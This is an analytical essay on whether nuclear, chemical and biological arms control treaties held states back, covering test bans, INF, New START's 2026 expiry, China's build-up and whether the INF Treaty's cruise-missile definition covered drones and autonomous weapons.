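Most of the decline in nuclear testing came before the treaty. Worldwide, governments carried out 57 tests in 1984, 18 in 1990 and 8 in 1992. The Soviet Union stopped in 1990 and the United States in 1992, as the Cold War ended. The Soviet Union had earlier tried to stop alone, holding no tests in 1986, but the United States held 14 that year and the Soviet Union resumed in 1987. France and China kept testing into 1996 and signed the treaty after they had finished. This fits the argument of Downs and colleagues that governments prefer treaties they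 can easily keep. Since 1996, though, only India, Pakistan and North Korea have openly tested, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*, and none of them has signed the treaty.

American weapons laboratories had used computers since the 1950s, mainly to develop ideas that they would then test. Fairly simple programs were enough because an explosion would show whether a design worked. After 1992 the laboratories had to judge ageing weapons without test explosions. In the mid-1990s the government created a programme to build much faster computers and more realistic models. The models use records from old tests, laboratory experiments and inspections of stored weapons to calculate how a warhead would behave as its materials age or when engineers replace a part.

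The Advanced Simulation & Computing Program's own history, *25 Years of Accomplishments* (2023), lists the computers that followed. In 1996, ASCI Red became the first to perform a trillion calculations a second. ASCI White cost $110 million and became the world's fastest computer in 2000, according to Route Fifty's *Lab's speedster paces at a rate of 12.3 TFLOPS* (2000). Roadrunner was the first to reach a thousand trillion calculations a second, in 2008. El Capitan, which led the world ranking in TOP500's *November 2025* (2025), performed 1.809 million trillion, about 1.8 million times the speed of ASCI Red.

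The end of testing thus moved part of nuclear weapons work into computing. The programme also gave early funding to InfiniBand, which became the most common technology for connecting processors in supercomputers, and helped to introduce machines with graphics processors. AI developers later used both technologies, so a ban on nuclear explosions may have slightly helped AI development, though this is an inference and commercial demand would probably have produced similar machines. Weapons laboratories are not the only buyers of supercomputers. In November 2026, El Capitan ranked second to a computer at China's National Supercomputing Center in Shenzhen, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026).

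### What designers lost

A substitute for nuclear test explosions can be good enough to maintain existing weapons but not to design new ones. During the Cold War, a new American missile or bomber usually came with a new warhead, and designers often needed several test explosions to check how it would perform in different conditions. For most of the time since 1992, the laboratories have instead repaired or modified existing designs. The last wholly new American warhead entered service around 1990, and some weapons in the stockpile are more than 40 years old.

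The test ban was not the only reason. Demand for new warheads fell after the Cold War, and in 2008 Congress refused to pay for a replacement warhead that its designers thought they could certify without testing. Simulation has also improved. Engineers used it to combine most versions of the B61 bomb into one, the B61-12, and to fit that bomb to the F-35 fighter before the aircraft was available. By 2023 the United States had five modification programmes under way, the most in the history of its nuclear weapons agency, and the simulation programme was preparing for new or fundamentally changed weapons. If these efforts succeed, the ban will have slowed new designs for about three decades without preventing them. The government's willingness to depend on the simulation programme's models for real weapons is stronger evidence of their reliability than the programme's own claims, since the programme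 has an interest in describing them as reliable.

The loss is probably greater for countries with fewer old tests to learn from. The United States has data from 1,030 tests and China from 45. Experts interviewed for Losey's *Experts* (2025) warned that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would follow and could catch up on nuclear knowledge. Their argument makes sense only if designers can still learn something from explosions that they cannot learn from simulation. It also suggests that the ban protects an American lead, much as Maurer thought other treaties did.

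Small explosions are harder to rule out. The treaty allows subcritical experiments, in which explosives compress nuclear material without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. From a distance, a very small nuclear explosion may be impossible to distinguish from a conventional blast or an earthquake. The treaty allows short-notice inspections only once it is in force. In 2026 the United States accused China of carrying out a very small test in June 2020. Kimball (2026) writes in *The CTBT at 30* that the available seismic data are inconclusive.

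President Trump has threatened to resume nuclear testing "on an equal basis". The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30*, remarks from September 2026, said that his administration had taken no active steps to do so that year. In 2023 the head of the American nuclear weapons agency suggested, as a partial solution, that the United States, Russia and China bring radiation detectors to each other's subcritical experiments. These visits would not require the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) to enter into force.

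### Two bans with different checks

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspections. The United States had already given up its own programme in 1969, partly because officials thought biological weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal, so accepting the ban was a small concession.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its programme. From the early 1970s it hid much of the work inside Biopreparat, an officially civilian organisation that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat, and it was 1992 before President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military was responsible. The convention may not have caused the expansion,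 because Soviet scientists were already asking for money to apply new genetic techniques to weapons. But it pushed the work into civilian institutes, where it was harder for outsiders to recognise.

Even this discovery did not lead to inspections. Coe and Vaynman cite a history of the Soviet programme by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who found that the United States opposed stronger monitoring in 1991 mainly to protect its own biodefence work. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement on inspections that other members had spent years negotiating. Defensive research uses many of the same microbes and laboratories as a weapons programme, so inspectors may learn sensitive information even when nobody is cheating.

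The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), which opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997, requires members to declare their weapons and factories, destroy them under observation, and accept inspections of their chemical industry. A member can also request a short-notice inspection of another's territory. The Soviet Union had long wanted inspections to be voluntary but began changing its position in the mid-1980s. In the United States, the office of the secretary of defense supported inspectors' "unimpeded" access to military and government sites in 1984. The military chiefs, the intelligence agencies and the State Department objected because they did not want to propose a rule that the United States could not accept itself. The final convention lets the inspected country protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons during a visit.

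By July 2023, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed all the chemical weapons they had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes, most of which had belonged to Russia and the United States. Part of this reduction would have happened anyway, because Congress ordered the destruction of most of the ageing American stock in 1985. But Congress was also paying for new chemical weapons to replace it. The United States stopped making those in 1990, when it agreed with Moscow to cut both stockpiles, and in 1991 President George H. W. Bush promised to destroy all American chemical weapons once the convention took effect. So the negotiations probably prevented a newer arsenal as well as eliminating an old one.

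Some members of the Chemical Weapons Convention broke its ban. Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and gave up its declared stock of about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Investigators from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the convention, later found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had used sarin in 2017 and chlorine in 2017 and 2018. The convention bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, but Syria did not have to declare its industrial chlorine because chlorine has many civilian uses. Part of Syria's chemical warfare had moved to a substance it could obtain legally.

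The OPCW also confirmed that attackers in Salisbury, England, in 2018 used Novichok, a type of nerve agent that the Soviet Union developed. Britain blamed Russia. Inspectors had certified in 2017 that Russia had destroyed its declared stock, but they could not certify that Russia had declared everything.

### Which features went with real reductions

| Agreement | What it left available | Verification | What happened |
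|---|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty | Sea- and air-launched missiles | Inspections and satellites | 2,692 missiles destroyed |
| START I | Stored warheads, extra bomber weapons | Inspections and satellites | Counted warheads fell by about 45% |
| 1963 test ban | Underground tests | Remote sensors | Testing continued underground |
| CTBT (not in force) | Simulation, subcritical experiments | Remote sensors | Full-scale tests became very rare |
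| BWC | Defensive research | None | Large secret Soviet programme |
| CWC | Civilian and defensive chemistry | Declarations and inspections | Declared stocks destroyed, some use continued |

A ban's breadth mattered most where a close substitute for the banned activity was available. When atmospheric nuclear tests were banned, designers moved to underground tests, which could do nearly everything atmospheric ones did. The broader ban on all nuclear test explosions restricted designers more, because simulation was a poorer substitute. But the Soviet Union ignored the BWC, which was as broad on paper as the CWC.

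The biological and chemical weapons conventions are the closest comparison for judging the effect of verification. Both banned a whole category of weapon that nuclear powers could manage without, but only the chemical convention (CWC) had inspections, and it led to the destruction of large stocks. The comparison is imperfect because chemical weapons are easier to count than microbes, which a laboratory can grow again from a small sample, and because the CWC came twenty years later, when Moscow and Washington were cooperating. The moratorium on nuclear testing can be verified without inspectors, since seismic stations can detect any explosion large enough to be of much use to a weapons designer.

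Low military value made reductions easier, but it does not explain the INF Treaty, which removed modern missiles that both sides had recently deployed. Political change explains that treaty better. The INF Treaty, START I, the CWC and the CTBT all date from 1987 to 1996, when Soviet and then Russian leaders wanted better relations with the West and had less money for weapons. The same leaders accepted inspections, so six agreements are too few to separate the effect of inspections from the effect of politics.

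Syria's case suggests how much inspections can achieve without political change. The government gave up most of its declared chemical arsenal under inspection during a civil war, but kept part of its programme hidden for another decade. OPCW teams began to visit undeclared sites only in 2025, after rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad.

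## What happens when a treaty ends, and does that show it was holding anyone back?

The end of a treaty gives another way to estimate its effect. If the treaty was constraining a state, that state should begin building what the treaty had forbidden. Little should change if the state would have held back anyway.

The results are easy to misread because states often leave a treaty when they already want to build, as Japan did in the 1930s. New construction after such an exit shows that the treaty had come to forbid something the state wanted, but not how long the state had wanted it. A treaty might last thirty years and constrain a government only in the last three, and the buildup afterward would look much the same as if the treaty had constrained it for all thirty. Whatever turned the government against the treaty, such as a new enemy, might also have led it to arm in other ways.

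A lack of new construction can mislead too. Missiles and submarines take years to design and build, so a state may seem restrained long after it has decided to expand. It may also hold back because it fears its rival's response, or because it planned its forces around the limit and can't quickly change them. Building soon after a treaty lapses is therefore fairly good evidence that the treaty was constraining a state by the time it ended, while a year or two without new construction is weak evidence that it wasn't.

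### Missile defence after 2002

The ABM Treaty ended on 13 June 2002, six months after President Bush gave notice. In July 2004 the United States lowered its first new interceptor into a silo at Fort Greely, Alaska. By the end of 2017 it had 44, with 40 in Alaska and 4 in California.

The treaty would have allowed this many interceptors, but not to defend the whole country. It would also have banned the US Navy's November 2020 test of a ship-based interceptor against a long-range missile. So the treaty was holding the United States back, at least in its last years. But 44 interceptors in fifteen years is fewer than half the treaty's limit of 100, and far fewer than the 1969 plan would have needed. Cost and unreliable technology kept the system small even without a treaty.

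The number of deployed warheads fell after the ABM Treaty ended, although the treaty's supporters had expected American defences to make Moscow build more. In May 2002 Bush and Vladimir Putin had signed the Moscow Treaty, which limited each country to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed strategic warheads by the end of 2012. Russia did respond to the end of the ABM Treaty by announcing the next day that it no longer felt bound by START II, which would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads. Dodge uses the fall in warheads to argue that missile defences do not drive an opponent to expand its arsenal. The example is weaker than it looks, because Bush had announced the American cuts in November 2001, before he gave notice of withdrawal, and Russia could not afford to replace all its old missiles.

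Russia may have responded with different weapons rather than more weapons. In 2018 Putin presented several new systems as answers to the American withdrawal, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile called Burevestnik. Russia claimed a 14,000-kilometre test flight for it in October 2025, but Kristensen and Korda (2026) judge in *World nuclear forces* that it is probably several years from deployment. Putin had an obvious motive to blame Washington for weapons that Russian designers may have wanted anyway. However, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) write in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* that Russia's leaders have long been convinced that American missile defences could one day undermine their ability to retaliate. If this account is right, the withdrawal affected the kind of weapons Russia developed more than the number.

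### Intermediate-range missiles after 2019

The United States left the INF Treaty on 2 August 2019. Sixteen days later it fired a ground-launched cruise missile more than 500 kilometres, a test the treaty would have banned. It could move quickly because the missile was a version of the naval Tomahawk, which the treaty had allowed. In April 2024 the US Army took Typhon, a land-based launch system for Tomahawks, to the Philippines.

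The United States had wanted such missiles before it left the treaty. It accused Russia of violations, but it also wanted more freedom in Asia, where China, never a party to the treaty, had built a large force of short- and medium-range missiles, as RAND's *New START's Expiration Will Make the World Less Safe* (2026) points out. The new American force is still small compared with the old one. A Typhon battery holds sixteen missiles ready to fire, whereas the United States destroyed 846 under the treaty.

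Russia did much of its missile building before the treaty ended. In 2014 the Obama administration accused it of developing and testing a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, and Moscow denied the charge. According to Kristensen and colleagues, debris examined in early 2026 confirmed that Russia had fired this missile at Ukraine. The treaty evidently banned a weapon Russia wanted but did not stop Russia from getting it.

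After the lapse, Russia offered a moratorium on deploying missiles in the banned range. It dropped the offer in August 2025, citing American deployments. But it had already fired a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, at Dnipro, Ukraine, in November 2024, and it has since deployed the Oreshnik to Belarus. American deployments were therefore probably not the main reason Russia dropped the offer, though they may have been one of several.

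Among these lapses, the INF case is the best evidence that a treaty had been constraining a state, because the United States began testing a forbidden weapon almost as soon as the treaty ended. It also gives some support to critics who say treaties bind only governments that keep their word.

### Open Skies and conventional forces in Europe

The Open Skies Treaty of 1992 let its members photograph one another's territory from unarmed aircraft. They made more than 1,500 flights after it took effect in 2002. The United States left in November 2020, complaining that Russia had restricted flights over some areas, and Russia left in December 2021.

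Open Skies was a transparency measure that did not cap weapons, so its end could not free members to build more of them. Members did lose information. The United States lost less than many smaller European countries, because its satellites had better cameras than the treaty aircraft and those countries had no satellites of their own. Commercial satellite companies filled part of the gap, and in late 2021 they published pictures of Russian troops gathering near Ukraine.

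The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe set limits on weapons, including 20,000 tanks each for NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact. Its members destroyed more than 50,000 tanks, guns, aircraft and other weapons. Russia suspended its participation in December 2007 and withdrew in November 2023. NATO's members then suspended their own participation.

Neither Russia nor NATO countries rushed to build weapons after Russia suspended the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe in 2007. Russia and most NATO countries were below their overall ceilings, and in 2008 Russia began reforms that made its army smaller. By then the ceilings were not the main reason forces stayed within them, although the treaty also limited where Russia could station its forces, which Moscow resented. The larger immediate loss was that Russia stopped exchanging data and admitting inspectors. Both Russia and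 European NATO members have expanded weapons production since 2022, but the war in Ukraine explains this much better than Russia's formal withdrawal, which came more than a year after the invasion.

### New START's limits and record

New START took effect on 5 February 2011 for ten years, with an option to extend it once for five more. It gave each country until 2018 to meet three limits:

- 1,550 deployed warheads
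- 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers
- 800 deployed and non-deployed missile launchers and bombers

The third limit made a breakout harder by stopping either side from keeping many spare launchers that it could quickly load. The treaty did not limit warheads in storage, and it counted each bomber as one warhead even though a bomber could carry many more.

The two governments exchanged data on their forces twice a year and notified each other when they moved missiles or changed the missiles' status. Each could also make up to eighteen inspections a year, during which inspectors could choose a missile and count the warheads it carried. By early 2023 they had made 328 inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications.

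Their declarations for the treaty's first day and for September 2022, the last set they exchanged, show that the limits affected them differently:

| | Limit | United States, 2011 | United States, 2022 | Russia, 2011 | Russia, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed missiles and bombers | 700 | 882 | 659 | 521 | 540 |
| Deployed warheads | 1,550 | 1,800 | 1,420 | 1,537 | 1,549 |

Only the United States had to make cuts to meet these two limits, which critics regard as proof that the treaty was one-sided. But Washington might have made similar cuts without the treaty. The American warhead total ended 130 below the limit, and in 2013 President Obama concluded that the United States could safely deploy up to a third fewer warheads than the treaty allowed.

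Russia, by contrast, was only one warhead below the treaty's limit in 2022. It also had missiles that could carry more warheads than they did, so the warhead limit probably constrained Russia, even though it required no reduction. The launcher limit did not, since Russia was 160 launchers below it.

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits* (2026) credits arms control with enabling the enormous fall in American and Russian stockpiles since the Cold War. Woolf (2026), in *Nuclear Norms in an Era of Renewed Nuclear Competition*, says instead that the two countries decided they needed fewer weapons as relations improved, and then wrote the lower numbers into treaties. The declarations fit Woolf's account quite well for the United States, but less well for Russia in 2022, when relations had become hostile and its total was still just under the limit.

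New START did not limit shorter-range, or tactical, nuclear weapons, yet Russia does not seem to have shifted much of its effort into them. The US government's estimate of Russian tactical warheads fell from 2,000–4,000 about fifteen years ago to 1,000–2,000 in recent years. Five years ago American commanders predicted a large increase, which has not happened so far. Russia did develop the Burevestnik and a nuclear-powered torpedo called Poseidon, which differ from the missiles and bombers the treaty counted, but neither adds many warheads.

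### From suspension to expiry

Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022 Russia refused to let them resume, and in February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, Russia would return only if the United States stopped supporting Ukraine and if future talks included France and Britain. In March 2023 a senior diplomat said that Moscow had stopped sharing information about its nuclear forces, including notices of missile tests (Isachenkov, 2023, *Russia stops sharing missile test info with US, opens drills*). Russia soon clarified that it would still announce ballistic missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement. The United States withheld its own data in return.

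Both governments said they would stay within the numerical limits. In its report on 2024, the State Department found no large-scale Russian activity above those limits, but thought Russia may have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number for part of the year. It reached this judgement without inspectors, using American satellites and other intelligence.

In September 2025 Putin offered to keep observing New START's main limits for one year after the treaty expired, without restoring inspections. President Trump told a reporter that this sounded like a good idea. But *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that the United States had not formally replied when the treaty ended on 5 February 2026. That day Trump called for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty". An American official later said that the United States had rejected the offer and called New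 START a "bad deal".

Washington cited Russia's conduct and China's growth as its reasons. Schneider (2026), in *No Extension of the New START Treaty?*, quotes Secretary of State Marco Rubio, who argued that Russia had stopped implementing the treaty in 2023, so keeping it would have made the United States "bind itself unilaterally". Rubio's argument is strong on inspections and data sharing, which Russia had ended, but weaker on the numerical limits, because Russia was offering to keep to them and American intelligence had found no large breach.

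On the day the treaty expired, Axios reported that American and Russian negotiators in Abu Dhabi had discussed an informal understanding to observe its limits for six months while they talked about a new treaty. Putin's spokesman confirmed the discussions, but American officials did not. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, pointed out that any such deal would have no verification and no agreed definition of a deployed weapon. Six months later, the two countries had no dialogue, according to a source cited in Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), and Russia saw no point in making new proposals.

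### What has changed since February 2026

Russia's foreign minister told parliament on 11 February that Russia would respect the limits as long as the United States did. Kristensen and colleagues think Russia still appears to be below them, but their estimate for March 2026 puts 892 warheads on land-based missiles and 704 on submarines. The total of 1,596 is slightly above the old limit of 1,550, even before counting bombers. Without declarations from Moscow, outsiders cannot tell whether Russia is a little above or below the limit.

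In May, Russia announced the first known successful flight of its Sarmat missile since 2022. The Sarmat was supposed to enter service in 2018 and will replace an old Soviet missile, so the test does not suggest that Russia is expanding its force.

American forces have changed little as well. In *United States nuclear weapons, 2026*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) estimate that the United States had about 1,770 deployed warheads in February 2026, including weapons stored at bomber bases, which New START did not count. Their 2024 estimate was the same, so the United States does not seem to have built up in anticipation of the treaty's end.

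In March 2026 the US Air Force tested a Minuteman III missile with two unarmed re-entry vehicles, the cones that carry warheads back through the atmosphere. The test is not clear evidence of a response to New START's expiry. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Test Launches Unarmed ICBM with Two Reentry Vehicles* notes similar tests with three vehicles in 2023 and 2024. The treaty allowed those tests because it capped the total number of warheads, not the number on each missile.

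After the treaty expired, Admiral Richard Correll, the commander of US Strategic Command, said that the United States faced the same threats as before and that whether to add warheads was still undecided (TWZ's *Number Of Nuclear Warheads New Sentinel ICBMs Will Carry*). The Air Force has said that it could put more warheads on its missiles and make all its B-52 bombers nuclear-capable if the president ordered it (TWZ's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads*).

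How much weight these quiet months deserve depends on what the two sides could have done in the time. The Federation of American Scientists and Kristensen and colleagues give these estimates for adding warheads to existing forces:

| | Extra warheads | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| American bombers | Up to 800 | Days or weeks |
| American submarines | 400–500 in practice | Many months |
| American land-based missiles | Up to 400 | Probably years |
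| Russian bombers | Hundreds | Hours or days |
| Russian submarines | 200–300 | Months |
| Russian land-based missiles | About 400 | Several years |

The United States had reasons besides New START to keep nuclear weapons off its bombers. It took the bombers off alert in 1992, long before the treaty, and loading them again would increase the risk of accidents and terrorist attacks. If the treaty had been the only constraint, crews could have loaded hundreds of weapons by the end of February. Ten months is too short to judge the treaty's effect on land-based missiles. Submarines are even harder to assess, because one can return to port and leave with more warheads without anyone outside the navy knowing. Jeffrey Lewis, a nuclear weapons scholar, expected American submarines to do this.

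To comply with New START, the US Navy disabled four of the twenty-four launch tubes on each of its fourteen missile submarines. In 2025 Congress provided $62 million to start reopening them after 1 March 2026. In March 2026 each boat still had twenty usable tubes (Correll, *More Columbia-class submarines?*, Defense One, 2026), and Howard's *Fewer Boomers. Fewer Tubes. More Adversaries* (2026) gave the same number in October.

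The money is a sign that some in Congress saw the treaty as a constraint, but reopening the tubes would not take the force far beyond the old limit. In September 2022 the United States had 220 missiles deployed on submarines, enough to fill eleven boats with twenty tubes each. Adding four missiles to each of those boats would raise the total number of missiles and bombers from 659 to 703.

Future submarines may keep the American force small for much longer. The Navy plans to replace its fourteen boats with at least twelve of the new Columbia class, which have sixteen tubes each. Twelve boats would cut the number of usable tubes from 280 to 192. The Federation of American Scientists writes that both countries planned their new weapons on the assumption that neither would exceed New START's limits. If so, the treaty may go on restraining the United States for decades, and comparing American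 forces before and after 2026 will understate its effect.

American restraint could have another cause. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, told senators in February 2026 that Russia could quickly pull ahead if both countries began adding warheads. A government that believed this would have good reason to hold off on adding warheads even without a treaty.

In August 2026 American officials described a review that would give tactical nuclear weapons a larger role. Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026) explains that the review may also put less emphasis on being able to destroy an enemy's nuclear forces, which has been one of the main arguments for a larger strategic arsenal. If the policy goes ahead, the United States will shift its attention to weapons that New START never limited, even though it is now free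 to build the ones the treaty did limit. So the treaty's limits can't be driving the shift.

### The Shenzhen declaration

Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and issued a short declaration. Its nuclear section repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. It announced no arms control talks (Reuters, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026) and set no date for the dialogue. It also included no reductions (Lotz, *Trump, Putin and Xi end historic nuclear summit with no major deal*, 2026). Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration.

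The three countries had said much the same in January 2022, together with Britain and France, so only the promised dialogue is new. Lewis (2026), in *The 700 Club*, proposes that each country use the dialogue to pledge to keep no more than 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers. By Lewis's count, the United States had 659 and Russia 540 in September 2022, and China had about 492 in 2025. Countries can count missiles and bombers fairly well by satellite, so the pledge could be a closed deal, with no inspectors.

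No country would have to dismantle anything, which makes the proposal easier to accept but less demanding. Even if China loaded every launcher it has, its total would be only about 642. The pledge would constrain a country only if it later wanted to build past 700. Like SALT I, it would not limit warheads. Lewis acknowledges that the pledge would not stop China from moving towards equality in warheads, and presents it as a way to gain time.

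### Do weapons cause more weapons?

Lewis expects China's build-up to push the United States to expand, which would then push Russia to do the same. Senator Ed Markey described a similar chain in which the United States adds warheads first, Russia follows and China uses both as an excuse. Both accounts reflect the action–reaction view of arms races. If each side builds mainly because the other does, a treaty can stop the cycle, which can restart when the treaty ends.

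Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne (2021), in *The "Action-Reaction" Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities*, use documents and interviews with former American officials to dispute the claim that American programmes drive the arms race and that American restraint would end it. They don't deny that rivals pay attention to each other's weapons. They quote Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, who said of the Soviet Union, "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build." They also cite a 1995 study for the Pentagon, which found that the Soviet Union responded to advances in American technology, but that the size of its arsenal depended mainly on the needs of its own defence industry.

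Their evidence shows more convincingly that rivals often fail to reciprocate restraint than that they ignore each other's build-ups. A government can respond to new enemy weapons and still take advantage when the enemy stops building. Many of their interviewees had worked on American nuclear policy, so had a stake in denying that it caused an arms race. An official Pentagon history they quote is more balanced. It found "complex patterns of mutual influence" and rejected sweeping generalisations, both about action and reaction and about fixed Soviet designs.

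In 1974 the strategist Colin Gray suspected that SALT I was encouraging the technological arms race. He went further in *House of Cards* (1992), arguing that arms control fails when it would be most useful. Political hostility produces weapons, he thought, rather than the reverse. Friendly states therefore have little need for arms control, while hostile states need it but will not give up weapons that matter to their aims.

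Dodge adds that the United States obeys its treaties to the letter and even holds back programmes that would violate only their "spirit", while its adversaries ignore rules that become inconvenient. On this view, a treaty's lapse should free the United States to build but change little for Russia, which was already doing what it wanted. The INF Treaty comes close to fitting this pattern.

Gray's argument fits much of the record. The deepest nuclear cuts came as the Cold War was ending, and New START followed an attempt to improve relations with Russia. By 2026 relations were bad and no replacement was in sight. The 1972 agreements are harder to explain, because the United States and the Soviet Union were still serious rivals and the ABM Treaty tightly limited weapons that both had begun to build. Gray could reply that relations were thawing at the time, but if any agreement counts as proof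 that hostility had eased, no evidence could contradict his theory.

New START's last years are a more demanding test, because they coincided with a major war in which the United States armed Russia's opponent. The cooperative parts failed first, as Gray would have predicted. Russia ended inspections and data exchanges, which required it to deal with American officials and reveal information. But Russia appears to have stayed roughly within the numerical limits throughout the war and for at least some months after they expired.

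Perhaps Russia could not do much more. Sanctions, poor industrial performance and the need for conventional weapons in Ukraine have slowed its nuclear programme. But adding stored warheads to existing missiles would have been cheaper than building new missiles, and Russia does not seem to have done this on a large scale either. It may have wanted to avoid provoking an American increase, in which case each side was still reacting to the other even as their relations collapsed.

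### China's build-up outside the treaties

No treaty has ever limited China's nuclear forces. Its stockpile more than doubled in about five years, to roughly 620 warheads in January 2026. Kristensen and Korda estimate that China now has more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than either the United States or Russia, although many of its silos may be empty. American officials expect it to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030.

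The critics see this as proof that politics drives arms. CSIS's *Three Truths About the End of New START* calculates that since 2010 China has increased its intercontinental missile force by 88%, while the United States has cut its own by 11%. If China had been copying the United States, it should have built less. The percentages exaggerate the contrast because China started with far fewer missiles, but the two forces did move in opposite directions.

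Supporters of the action–reaction view reply that China was responding to other American weapons. It may fear that the United States could destroy most of a small Chinese arsenal in a first strike and shoot down what was left. In May 2026 Xi and Putin jointly condemned Trump's plan for interceptors on the ground and in space (Gulf Today, 2026) and criticised Washington for letting New START expire. The timing does not settle whether missile defence caused China's expansion. Researchers found the first of its large new silo fields in 2021, nineteen years after the United States left the ABM Treaty. China may have reacted slowly, as its industry and ambitions grew, but many other explanations are possible over so long a period.

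Supporters of treaties can instead point out that the United States and Russia, which had a legal limit, kept their deployed warheads at or below about 1,550, while China, which had none, expanded its arsenal quickly. But the United States and Russia already had thousands of warheads and China had a few hundred, so they did not have the same reasons to build. China might also have refused any limit that would have held it back, and in February 2026 its ambassador for disarmament said it would not join disarmament negotiations at this stage.

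The clearest reaction to China's build-up has come from the United States. In 2023 a bipartisan congressional commission recommended options for a larger US arsenal because the country would soon face two major nuclear rivals. In June 2024 a Biden administration official warned that the United States might need to deploy more warheads in the coming years. New START was still in force on both occasions. Many critics of the action–reaction view also support a US expansion because of these two rivals, so they accept that at least one government reacts to its rivals' weapons. They disagree with their opponents mainly about whether Russia and China react to American weapons.

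If the United States expands its nuclear forces in the next few years, China's arsenal will be at least as likely a cause as the end of New START. The treaty would have prevented a large American increase for as long as it lasted, but China's buildup had already weakened American support for renewing it.

### Danger without an arms race

The end of a treaty can increase the danger of war even if neither side builds more weapons. RAND's commentary predicts no immediate Cold War-style race, partly because Washington and Moscow are now more confident that they could retaliate after an attack. But it concludes that the world has become less safe, because governments that share less information and hold fewer regular talks are more likely to misjudge each other in a crisis.

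Uncertainty also affects how many weapons a government thinks it needs. In September 2022, Russia declared 1,549 deployed warheads. Kristensen and colleagues write that it could in theory increase its deployed arsenal by up to 60%, to nearly 2,500. American planners who cannot check how many warheads Russia has added may prepare for the higher number. Russian planners, who have lost the same information about the United States, may do the same. The Federation of American Scientists expects such worst-case planning to increase spending on nuclear forces and on other forces, including missile defence, cyber weapons and AI.

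Britain's extra battleships of 1909 show that mistaken fears can have this effect. The failed American prediction about Russian tactical weapons shows that a government with modern satellites can still overestimate a rival. Intelligence still reduces the problem. Without inspections, American agencies could rule out a large Russian breach in 2024, but not a small one. A few dozen extra warheads would make little military difference between arsenals of this size, so the main risk is that confidence will keep falling as the last declarations grow older.

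Much of the information the treaty provided was lost before it expired in February 2026. Inspectors had not visited since 2020, and the two governments had stopped exchanging data in 2023. If losing that information causes an arms race, one had about three years to begin before the limits expired, but the number of deployed American warheads did not rise in that time. The legal limits may have reassured planners until they expired, even though planners could no longer check compliance closely.

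## Does the loss of these treaties remove any restraint on military AI?

New START's expiry lifted no legal limit on military AI, because the treaty contained none. The *New START Treaty* capped long-range missiles, heavy bombers, launchers and warheads, and Article V let both countries modernise whatever they kept. A missile with AI in its guidance system would have counted the same as any other. The INF Treaty, which ended in 2019, is a harder case because, although it did not regulate AI either, its definition of a cruise missile was broad enough to include some drones.

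### Attack drones under the INF Treaty

Article II of the *INF Treaty* (1987) defines a cruise missile as an "unmanned, self-propelled vehicle" that stays in the air by aerodynamic lift for most of its flight. The treaty banned the United States and the Soviet Union from building, testing or keeping ground-launched cruise missiles that delivered a weapon and had a range of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The ban applied regardless of how the vehicle found its target, so it would have covered an autonomous weapon that chose its own target as well as a drone that flew to fixed coordinates.

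Russia argued that American armed drones met this definition. In a July 2014 statement quoted by the Arms Control Association, its foreign ministry said that they "clearly fall under" the category of land-based cruise missiles. The association's *Russia Still Violating INF Treaty, U.S. Says* reports that Moscow repeated the complaint in 2015 and that Rose Gottemoeller rejected it for the State Department.

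The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* sets out the American reply. These drones have pilots on the ground, so they are not necessarily "unmanned" in the treaty's sense. A drone also releases its weapons and returns to base like an aircraft, whereas a cruise missile destroys itself. The State Department made the same distinction in a December 2017 fact sheet, reproduced in Defense Mirror's *US Refutes Russian Allegations of US Noncompliance with INF Treaty* (2017). It argued that "missile" applied only to one-way systems, so reusable drones such as the Predator and Reaper were legal.

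The wording of Article II favours Russia, since it makes no exception for vehicles that return. But Article VII defines a cruise missile's range as the distance it can fly before its fuel runs out, measured to "the point of impact", which makes little sense for an aircraft designed to land. The argument about remote pilots is weaker, because it would not have exempted an autonomous drone, which has no remote pilot. The two governments never settled the dispute.

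Even on the American reading, the treaty banned one-way attack drones, which fly into their target and explode, if they were launched from the ground and could fly at least 500 kilometres. The War Zone's *U.S. Needs To Be Building Tens Of Thousands Of Shahed-136 Clones* notes that such weapons blur the line between drones and cruise missiles. Since 2 August 2019 the United States and Russia have been free to build, test and deploy them.

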